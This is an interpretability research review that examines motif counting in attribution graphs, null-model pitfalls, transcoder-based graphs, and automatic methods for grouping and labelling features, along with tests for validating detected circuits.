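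Overlap that passes these comparisons is worth testing with an intervention. Researchers can patch a shared part between the two tasks, as Feucht and colleagues did with sums and months, or repair one circuit by making it act like the other, as in the coloured-objects experiment. Either test can show that the shared parts do the same job in both tasks, which a Jaccard index cannot. Researchers then have to work out what that job is, which nobody has yet done for the 14 shared MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B.

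## Counting wiring patterns in attribution graphs

The Jaccard index can find a motif only if two circuits use the same heads, neurons or edges. Another approach ignores what the nodes are and compares only how they connect, so it can find the same wiring pattern in two circuits with no parts in common. Biologists developed this approach for gene networks, and researchers have recently applied it to attribution graphs, where the feedforward loop seems to be everywhere. How much we can learn about language models from this depends mostly on the null model.

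### Counting three-node patterns

In 2002, Ron Milo, Uri Alon and colleagues proposed counting every small subgraph in a network, usually every set of three nodes, and comparing the counts with those in randomised versions of it. A pattern is a motif if it is much more common in the real network. Social scientists were already studying three-node patterns under the name "triad census", as *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* (2016) recounts.

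Alon's main example is the network of genes that regulate one another in the bacterium *E. coli*. According to a *Book Review* of Alon's textbook *Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, this network has 424 nodes, 519 connections and 42 feedforward loops. A random network would have 1.7 ± 1.3 feedforward loops.

The Z-score expresses such an excess in standard deviations. *Multilayer Network of Language* (2015), which applies the method to networks of words, defines it for pattern $i$ as

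$$Z_i = \frac{N_i^{\text{orig}} - \langle N_i^{\text{rand}} \rangle}{\sigma_i^{\text{rand}}}$$

where $N_i^{\text{orig}}$ is the count in the real network, and $\langle N_i^{\text{rand}} \rangle$ and $\sigma_i^{\text{rand}}$ are the mean and standard deviation over the randomised ones. For the loops in *E. coli*, $Z = (42 - 1.7)/1.3 = 31$. Large networks tend to have larger Z-scores, so researchers compare networks by a normalised profile, which keeps only the relative sizes of the scores:

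$$\text{TSP}_i = \frac{Z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j Z_j^2}}$$

Three nodes can be connected in 16 ways. The manual for igraph, a software library for analysing graphs, lists a standard code for each. The digits count the pairs of nodes with a two-way edge, with a one-way edge and with no edge. Only six of the 16 classes are possible in a graph without cycles:

| Code | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 003 | No edges |
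| 012 | One edge |
| 021D | Fan-out: B sends to A and C |
| 021U | Fan-in: A and C send to B |
| 021C | Chain: A sends to B, which sends to C |
| 030T | Feedforward loop: A sends to B and C, and B sends to C |

The other ten contain a two-way edge or a three-node cycle, so they cannot occur in an attribution graph, where every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one.

### A five-node example

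*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A much simplified version of the paper's graph has five nodes: "Dallas" (D), "Texas" (T), "say a capital" (C), "say Austin" (S) and the output "Austin" (A). Its six edges are D→T, T→S, C→S, T→A, C→A and S→A, and its five nodes form ten triples.

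| Class | Triples | Count |
|---|---|---|
| One edge | DTC, DCS, DCA, DSA | 4 |
| Chain | DTS, DTA | 2 |
| Fan-in | TCS, TCA | 2 |
| Feedforward loop | TSA, CSA | 2 |

A common way to judge whether two loops is a lot is to compare the graph with a null model that shuffles the edges but keeps the number going into and out of each node. Only four graphs meet this condition, including the original. All four contain T→S and T→A, so they differ only in the other four edges.

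| Graph | Other edges | Feedforward loops | Triples with a two-way edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | D→T, C→S, C→A, S→A | 2 | 0 |
| Shuffle 1 | D→S, C→T, C→A, S→A | 2 | 0 |
| Shuffle 2 | D→A, C→T, C→S, S→A | 2 | 0 |
| Shuffle 3 | D→A, C→S, C→A, S→T | 0 | 3 |

The average number of loops is 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the original's Z-score for loops is +0.58. Its Z-score for triples with a two-way edge is −0.58. In the normalised profile, loops and chains each score +0.33, and the three classes with a two-way edge that appear in the last graph each score −0.33.

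All of these scores come from the last graph, in which "Texas" and "say Austin" feed each other. A transformer cannot have such mutual connections within one forward pass, because its layers run in order. Without that graph, every arrangement has exactly two loops and the excess disappears.

### Building an attribution graph

The features in an attribution graph come from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate an MLP block. It takes the block's input, activates a few features and uses them to predict the block's output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

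A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer transformer predicted the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add error nodes that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values the original model used on that prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output.

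With those values fixed, features affect one another linearly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between the two, through the residual stream and the OV matrices of attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input. If they have weights of 3, 1 and −0.5, the feature receives 3.5, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

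Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The program takes the absolute values of the weights and rescales them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these rescaled weights, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes but reduce the explained behaviour by only 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes, stricter settings left 27, and more lenient settings left 236.

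An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas graph by suppressing the "Texas" features in the original and activating "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

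*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that one node often influences another by several routes of different lengths. For example, "Texas" and "say a capital" promote "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin". The paper compares this to Alon's coherent feedforward loop, in which the direct and indirect routes push the target in the same direction. The observation comes from reading many graphs, without a count or a null model. The residual stream makes such shortcuts likely because whatever a feature writes remains available to every later layer unless something cancels it.

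### The missing half of induction

Fixing the attention weights makes the edges easy to calculate, but the graph then omits how heads determine where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", as an induction head would. The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it lacks the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is half of the induction mechanism and would explain why the model attended to "Sally".

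The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. For a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features at option B but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Counting patterns in such a graph cannot recover the missing steps. These graphs have no edges for influences on keys or queries, so they also omit the connection in the classic induction circuit from the previous-token head to the later head's key.

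Newer graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), fill part of this gap by also including attention features. For each attention feature, a tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to where it attends. A triad census would need some changes to use this information, because an attention score depends on a query and a key together, while an ordinary edge joins one source to one target.

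### Loops in 99 graphs

Lin and colleagues also list circuit-motifs, an open-source program by Michael J. Kenney. It runs a triad census on graphs from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and attribution graphs. Kenney applied it to 99 graphs of 24 to 433 nodes each. The prompts included arithmetic, code, factual recall, creative writing and safety. The program made 1,000 shuffled versions of each graph.

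| Pattern | Kenney's result | Average Z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop (030T) | More common than chance in all 99 graphs | +25.7 |
| Chain (021C) | More common in 97% | +19.8 |
| Five classes with a two-way edge | Less common in 99 to 100% | −15 to −17 |
| Three-node cycle (030C) | Less common in 98% | not given |

(Kenney describes 021C as one node sending to two others. That is 021D, the fan-out, while 021C is the chain.)

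The profiles were similar across all task types, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.998. Kenney also ran a single prompt through Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The loop was prominent in all three, and their profiles had similarities of 0.86 to 0.91. Kenney takes these results as evidence of a shared wiring signature, though one prompt is very little evidence for comparing models.

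### Loops that come from the null model

Kenney says the shuffled graphs kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges and allowed edges to run only from earlier layers to later ones, but the results in the table rule out the second condition. If every edge ran forward, the shuffled graphs, like the real ones, would contain no two-way edges or cycles. The mean and standard deviation of those counts would both be zero, and the Z-score would be undefined. A score of −15 is possible only if some shuffled graphs contained these patterns.

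This also inflates the score for loops, as it did in the five-node example. The size of the effect is easy to estimate for one of Kenney's graphs, which traces the refusal of a request for bomb-making instructions. It has 69 nodes, 876 edges and a Z-score of +19.0 for loops. Its 69 nodes make 2,346 pairs and 52,394 triples. If the edges joined random pairs but always ran forward, the expected number of loops would be

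$$52{,}394 \times \left(\tfrac{876}{2346}\right)^3 \approx 2{,}700$$

If the edges could run in either direction, each of the 4,692 possible edges would be present with probability $p = 876/4692 \approx 0.19$. A loop can fit on three nodes in six ways and must have no reverse edges, so the expected number falls to

$$6 \times 52{,}394 \times p^3 (1-p)^3 \approx 1{,}100$$

The gap is smaller if shuffling preserves each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. Nodes near the input have mostly outgoing edges and nodes near the output have mostly incoming ones, so most edges still run forward after shuffling. A similar rough calculation gives about 1,900 loops for this null model. A random graph whose edges all run forward would still have about 40% more than that, which would probably give it a large Z-score. Some of the reported enrichment therefore reflects only the order of the layers,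 and it's impossible to tell from the published figures whether any would remain after correcting for that.

Network researchers have met this problem before. *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* warns that a null model that ignores a network's hierarchy or division into blocks can produce false motifs and false anti-motifs (patterns that seem unusually rare). Fodor, Brand and colleagues also criticise the assumptions of standard methods in *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*.

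The similarity between tasks is hard to interpret for the same reason. Ten of the 16 classes are impossible in every real graph, so their negative scores make any two profiles look alike. Kenney also found that scores for 11 of the 16 classes differed significantly between types of task. At least five of those 11 must be impossible classes. These classes never occur in the real graphs, so their scores can differ only because the shuffled graphs differ.

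The choice of tools affects the profile too. When Kenney pruned a single graph to different degrees, the resulting profiles had similarities between 0.84 and 0.99, as large a change as switching models. In 21 prompts traced with both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders, the loop always outscored the chain with single-layer transcoders, but the chain narrowly outscored the loop in 13 of the prompts with a cross-layer one. A cross-layer feature can replace a series of similar features in successive layers. For one prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path of 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones.

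### A fairer null model

A better null model would keep every node in its layer and at its token position. A program would shuffle the edges by repeatedly picking two, A→B and C→D, and swapping their targets to make A→D and C→B. It would accept a swap only if both new edges ran from an earlier layer to a later one, neither went back to an earlier token, and neither duplicated an existing edge. It should also preserve the number of edges between each pair of layers; otherwise, an excess of short or long connections could look like an excess of loops. The ten impossible classes would then be absent from both the real and the shuffled graphs, and the program could leave them out.

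Pruning keeps nodes that strongly influence the output, which probably favours converging routes even in a random graph, so it needs its own control. A fair comparison would require shuffling the full graph, pruning each shuffled copy the same way, and then counting the loops. If the real graphs still had more loops, that would be evidence of structure in the replacement model's wiring.

Even this test would count overlapping loops as separate evidence. In *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks*, Chen, Matejek and colleagues warn that comparing raw counts with a null model can mislead, for example when many copies of a pattern in a dense cluster share the same nodes and edges. In Kenney's graph for the Dallas prompt, one "say a capital" feature in layer 14 is the target of five loops. Finding the largest set of loops that share no edges would show whether the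 pattern occurs throughout the graph or only around a few hubs.

Each of these graphs also describes only one prompt. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin) instead links features in Gemma 3 that are active together across a million tokens. These links show that two features occur together, but not that one causes the other to activate.

### What a feedforward loop does

A census can be useful even if loops are no more common than expected by chance, because it gives researchers a list of loops to inspect. Kenney ranked the loops in the Dallas graph by the strength of their edges. The strongest were in the first two layers and carried the words "state", "capital" and "Dallas" into more abstract features. Another group, in layers 10 to 16, connected a feature for Austin and Texas to features that promote "Austin" as the answer. In a third group, near the output, one direct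 edge was negative, so a general "capital" feature suppressed a later feature directly while promoting it indirectly.

Kenney suggests that these loops may filter out weak evidence. Some loops in gene networks do this by switching on the target only when signals arrive by both routes. The attribution graph can't establish this for a transformer, because a feature's incoming edges add up and one strong route could exceed the threshold alone. To test this, a researcher could block each route separately in the original model. If the loop requires both, the target should become inactive each time. Each loop would need its own test, because the simulations by Ingram and colleagues showed that one wiring pattern can behave in many ways.

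### Predicting faulty reasoning from graph features

Graph structure can also be tested by whether it predicts something, which avoids the null-model problem. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) studied errors in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its intermediate steps. For their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), they trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, built an attribution graph for each step and trained a classifier to recognise faulty steps from their graphs.

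The classifier uses three groups of measurements. The first describes the graph as a whole, including its number of active features and the model's confidence in its output. The second describes the strength and influence of individual features and how many are active in each layer. The third describes the graph's shape, such as its density, its hubs and how well its nodes connect.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen faulty step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%. Zhao and colleagues tested the classifier on Boolean logic, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

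| Tested on | Trained on Boolean logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 65.2% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% | 62.6% |

CRV outperforms the other methods when it is trained and tested on the same kind of task, but it transfers poorly. When it is trained on one task and tested on another, three of the six scores are within about 6 points of guessing. The graphs therefore contain information about errors, but they show little sign of a general pattern for faulty reasoning. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, the classifier also has to wrongly flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% on GSM8K.

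Wiring contributed the least to these results. Leaving out the measurements of shape reduced the arithmetic score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out those of individual features reduced it to 88.3%. The groups of measurements may overlap, so these drops don't reflect all the information in each. But CRV keeps most of its score without any measurement of shape, and the measurements Zhao and colleagues describe don't include counts of three-node patterns, so its success isn't evidence that feedforward loops matter.

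The graphs were more helpful for finding the cause of a particular error. In evaluating $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$, Llama correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added the remaining 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening an underactive feature. Both repairs depended on knowing what a feature represents, which counts of wiring patterns leave out.

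### Similar circuits across model families

The 52 to 82% similarity between arithmetic circuits, mentioned earlier, comes from Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models through Scalable Attribution*. They extracted circuits from attribution graphs, matched features between models by how closely their activations correlate, and calculated the Jaccard index of the edges.

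| Models compared | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

For arithmetic, the similarity across model families is 68 to 73%, not 52 to 82%. The 82% comes from two models in the same family, and the 52% comes from a different task.

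The 82% is also impossible under the paper's own definition. The arithmetic circuit has 3,412 edges in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the Jaccard index could be at most

$$\frac{3{,}412}{8{,}923} \approx 0.38$$

The reported 0.74 for factual questions is also too high, since circuits of 4,891 and 9,234 edges could reach at most 0.53. Perhaps the calculation matched several edges in the larger model to one edge in the smaller, but the paper doesn't describe doing this. Until Uddin and colleagues explain the discrepancy, none of these figures is good evidence that motifs recur across families.

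The comparison also lacks a baseline. Matching each feature to the one it correlates with best will produce some shared edges by chance, and the paper does not report how many. Applying the same matching procedure to an arithmetic circuit in one model and a factual circuit in another would give a useful estimate. The circuits also leave out attention patterns, so this method could not detect induction even if its figures were correct.

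## Grouping and labelling features so that graphs can be compared

Matching features one by one, as Uddin and colleagues did, can miss similarities between graphs, because two graphs can carry out the same computation with different features. A forum post from November 2025, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, compared two graphs from Gemma-2-2B, one for the prompt about Dallas and one for the same prompt about Oakland. Only 25 features appeared in both, or 12.8% of those in the Dallas graph. (The post's summary gives about 64%, presumably from a different count.) Yet the graphs had much the same layout. In each, 55 features in layers 7 to 22 promoted the answer, "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland.

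*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found little overlap between graphs for two related concepts, truthfulness and reasoning: their Jaccard index stayed below 0.07. Overlap was also low between graphs for the same concept, so the low index is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

In a joint review of circuits research in August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised another problem with single-prompt graphs. They call them "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Transcoders can make this problem worse by splitting geometric structure into separate features. For example, other researchers had found that models represent numbers on a helix, but the graphs for addition contained separate lookup features for different combinations of inputs.

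The review's open questions included whether researchers could automate the analysis of a graph, whether they could merge graphs from many prompts, and whether in-context learning draws on an existing "repertoire of computational motifs". Answering the last question from attribution graphs would require units larger than single features, and names for those units that mean the same thing in every graph.

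### Grouping by hand

A supernode is a set of features that researchers treat as one node because the features seem to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues made their supernodes by hand. The researcher starts at the output and works back through the most influential features, reading the passages that activate each one and checking which words it promotes. The researcher then groups features with similar roles, names each group, and keeps revising until the graph makes sense.

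Grouping and labelling the features in a graph takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, so annotating all of them would take one person about seven years of full-time work.

Researchers can test the finished groups by steering, or strengthening or suppressing features while the model runs. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates this on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" supernode made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York.

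### Probe prompting

The forum post was an early account of probe prompting. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) later tested the method with interventions. The probe-prompting program starts with the graph for one prompt and keeps the features that account for 95% of the influence on the output. A language model lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short sentences about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program runs these sentences through the model being studied and records where each feature is most active. It then uses fixed thresholds to assign each feature one of four roles.

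| Role | Main rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | Peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the sentences | Texas |
| Output promoter | Peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Active across much of the sentence | (capital) related |
| Concept | Peaks on several related words | Hopper, for a feature that responds to the painter and his work |

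Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The test sentences help because a feature's activity on a single prompt can be misleading. One feature in layer 20 peaked weakly on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a detector for that word. In another sentence it was about 17 times as active on "the", just before "capital", and the program named it "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas prompt, the program grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. These accounted for 83% of the weighted influence on the nodes in the simplified graph, compared with 70% for a hand-made version with 21 features. This score mainly reflects which features are included. The forum post found that it hardly changed when the same features were grouped differently.

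A better test is to swap one entity for another. To change Indiana to Minnesota, for example, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features grouped under Indiana and its capital, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. Only the Dallas graph had hand-made groups, so they compared the methods by trying to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin".

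| Features amplified | States where it worked, out of 49 | Average number of features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic supernodes | 40 | 96.5 |
| Hand-made supernodes | 38 | 4.0 |
| The 100 most influential features, without groups | 6 | 100 |
| Hand-made supernodes with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

The result for shuffled labels is good evidence that the labels matter. The comparison with ungrouped features is less fair, because the grouped features had seven chances per state, one for each combination of the city, state and capital groups. The automatic groups did about as well as the hand-made ones but used 24 times as many features, so many of those features probably contribute little.

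Across all pairs of states, swaps worked 73% of the time, against 0.7% for random features from the same layers. The 73% figure is for the best combination of groups for each pair, with the strength tuned. Using all three groups at a fixed strength worked only 31% of the time. With the best combination, swaps worked 78% of the time for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters.

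### ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group parts of a model by what causes them to activate and what they do to the answer. Their system takes a set of related prompts and builds graphs whose nodes are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For a neuron with activation $m$, it calculates two lists of numbers on each prompt:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}$$

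Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the logit of one of the model's top candidate answers. The first list gives each token's estimated contribution to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's estimated contribution to each answer. The input list covers the whole prompt because the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

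To compare two neurons, the system takes the cosine similarity $a$ of their input lists and $b$ of their output lists, sets negative values to zero, and combines them:

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, $s$ is 0.18, while a plain average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions score zero. The method then averages $s$ over the prompts in which both neurons appear. A clustering algorithm uses these averages to group the neurons into as many supernodes as the researcher chooses.

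Next, a language model proposes several descriptions of the words that activate each supernode. A second model uses only a description to predict how much each word matters, and the system keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. For each supernode's effects on the answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 both proposes the descriptions and makes the predictions. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the description of the activating words and the description of the effects into one short label.

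On eight hand-made supernodes for the Dallas prompt, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison is biased towards the system because it kept the best of 20 attempts according to the same score.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking five pills at once. They grouped neurons across 150 variants of the prompt. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though incoherent answers also rose from 5% to 21%. The label "urgent medication reminders" was misleading. Switching off that supernode eliminated the harmful answers, and Arora and colleagues think the supernode helps the model follow instructions in general.

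### Asking a language model to sort the features

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) takes a simpler approach. GPT-5 mini describes each feature in a Gemma-2-2B graph from five passages that activate it and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, using their descriptions, the prompt and Gemma's top three predictions. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, then merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

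The team compared the results with human annotations of 15 reference graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick out which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member. In the other, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated a member.

| Groups | Picking the feature | Picking the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
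| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The second test is more informative because GPT-5 mini made its groups from feature descriptions, and a test that uses the same kind of description favours those groups. In both tests, the wrong options came from features outside any group, so a program could score well even if it often confused one group with another.

Patel and colleagues also ran the program on 100 questions about capitals, half with a state as the middle step and half with a country. It found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their strength raised it.

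Finally, they annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was on its own, the team reviewed the top 10 by hand, and two seemed worth reporting. One was for "the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained river features although the text had not mentioned water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may have been planning ahead. In the other, groups for several Academy Award categories were active at once. The search was for unusual individual graphs, not for patterns that several graphs share.

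### Clustering features by the tokens around them

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, grouped features by comparing networks of tokens, without using attribution graphs. They took 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 small and built a network for each. The nodes are the 30 tokens that occur most often near the feature's strong activations, and an edge joins two tokens that occur together at least three times. Their program labels each node by how often its token occurs with the others, ignoring which token it is. It then compares the shapes of the networks and divides the features into ten clusters.

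To evaluate the clusters, the team labelled each feature by whether its tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture. Purity is the share of features whose label matches the most common one in their cluster.

| Basis for clustering | Overall purity |
|---|---|
| Counts of each token (a histogram) | 0.854 |
| Token networks | 0.760 |
| Directions the features write | 0.754 |

The simple histogram clearly did better, although it had an advantage because the labels came from the same token lists. The networks' score is also less impressive than it looks. The clusters based on directions had a purity of 0.754, both overall and among clusters dominated by symbols, and no cluster consisted mostly of letters. This suggests that symbols dominated every cluster, in which case a single cluster containing all the features would also score about 0.754.

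The networks produced some clusters dominated by letters, which the directions did not. But the "motifs" in the title are patterns in the synthetic text that activated a feature, so they do not show what the model computes with that feature.

### When two features belong together

These tools can group the same pair of features differently. Suppose two features both peak on "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Probe prompting would merge them because it groups features only by where they are active. ADAG would keep them separate. The program by Patel and colleagues might merge or separate them, depending on whether the descriptions include the effect on the output.

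In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each feature by the model's internal states at the tokens where that feature is most active. They then calculate how far one feature's states would have to move to match another's, and group features that are a short distance apart into a supernode.

Cao and colleagues' method comes closest to finding motifs because it also looks for groups that recur. It sorts the features in several circuits for similar tasks into supernodes, then clusters the features that often share one. On circuits for continuing numbered sequences, it found one group that detects an opening bracket and another that they call induction features. But their example of an induction feature is inactive on "02" and active on "03", which sounds more like Gould and colleagues' successor heads than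 like copying. Testing the feature on a repeated sequence of random numbers could distinguish the two, because the sequence has an earlier copy to follow but no numerical order.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) also combines graphs, but only for different phrasings of one fact. It tracks each feature regardless of token position and pools its scores $\Phi(p)$ over $m$ phrasings:

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

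With $\rho = \tfrac12$, a feature that scores 1 on all three phrasings gets a combined score of 1, while one that scores 3 on a single phrasing and 0 on the others gets 0.33. With $\rho = 2$, the first feature still gets 1, but the second gets 1.73. Combining scores this way can identify features that recur across phrasings, but it cannot match two different features that do the same job.

| Tool | What it does with several prompts |
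|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Groups each graph separately, and matching names link the graphs |
| ADAG | Groups neurons once for a whole set of related prompts |
| Patel and colleagues | Annotates each graph separately |
| Cao and colleagues | Finds features that share a supernode in many circuits |
| *Circuit-Diff* | Pools the scores of each feature over several phrasings |

### How labels create and hide patterns

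How abstract a description should be matters for labels too, as the graphs for Dallas and Oakland show.

| Labels | Dallas graph | Oakland graph | Matching edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Dallas → Texas → Austin | Oakland → California → Sacramento | 0 of 2 |
| By role | city → state → capital | city → state → capital | 2 of 2 |
| General | place → place → place | place → place → place | 2 of 2 |

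The general labels would also match a graph that goes from a city to its country to a neighbouring country, but probe prompting mostly produces specific names. Birardi and Paulo could swap one state for another because their dataset already recorded which names were the city, state and capital. ADAG has no direct way to match neurons for Texas with neurons for California because it gives a similarity of zero to two neurons that never appear in the same graph.

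A wrong label can make a graph appear to contain a pattern that it doesn't. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the group of features labelled "Kansas", the model named Hutchinson, another city in the state, instead of the capital, Topeka. They suspect that these features represent cities in Kansas. If so, a search for graphs that go from a city to its state would count this one by mistake.

A language model may also add a step that the features don't support. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt when it groups the features, so it could add Texas just because the prompt mentions Dallas. If it adds the same steps to every question about capitals, the graphs will look more alike than they are. Patel and colleagues' steering results make this unlikely for most of their capitals questions, but a large search would need such tests for each new pattern. These tests are still difficult to automate. *Can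 Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents often propose useful explanations of circuits but fail to validate them, because their test plans are incomplete or their code doesn't run.

Different names can also hide a match. When Arora and colleagues switched off a supernode labelled "capital city first token" in Llama, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Texas". Lin got the same change in Gemma by suppressing a supernode labelled "capital". A program could find this match by comparing the effects of suppressing each group instead of requiring identical names.

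## Checking that a detected motif is real

A detector scores every part of a model, and a labelling program nearly always assigns a name, even when the model doesn't contain the motif. Researchers can catch most of these false detections with five tests, listed in the suggested order.

| Test | Mistake it catches | How the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| Run the detector on the same architecture with random weights | The score reflects the text or the architecture, not anything the model learned | The random model scores about as well as the trained one |
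| Ablate the detected parts, then other parts of the same number and type | Any removal of that size does the same damage | Both removals cost about the same, or the first also ruins unrelated tasks |
| Patch the one thing the parts supposedly carry | The parts matter for some other reason | The answer gets worse but doesn't change to the one the role predicts |
| Repeat on prompts that played no part in the search | The match depends on one template | The effect shrinks when the wording changes |
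| Repeat on other random seeds and model families | The match is a quirk of one training run | Parts of the second model have the score but not the effect |

### Random weights

When Balogh ran the search for membership-testing heads on a model with random weights, it found none. Sparse dictionaries have done much worse on this control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described 100 features from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens really activated each feature. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the trained and random versions' scores largely overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the team gave each token a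 new random vector every time it occurred.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that the random-model features sampled in the paper's appendix all responded to a single token. Such features are the easiest to describe, and even a random network can preserve information about which token it received. Heap and colleagues' measurements support this point. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The gap in scores was also wider in small models. The result therefore discredits the average score as evidence of learning, but it doesn't discredit every feature in a trained model.

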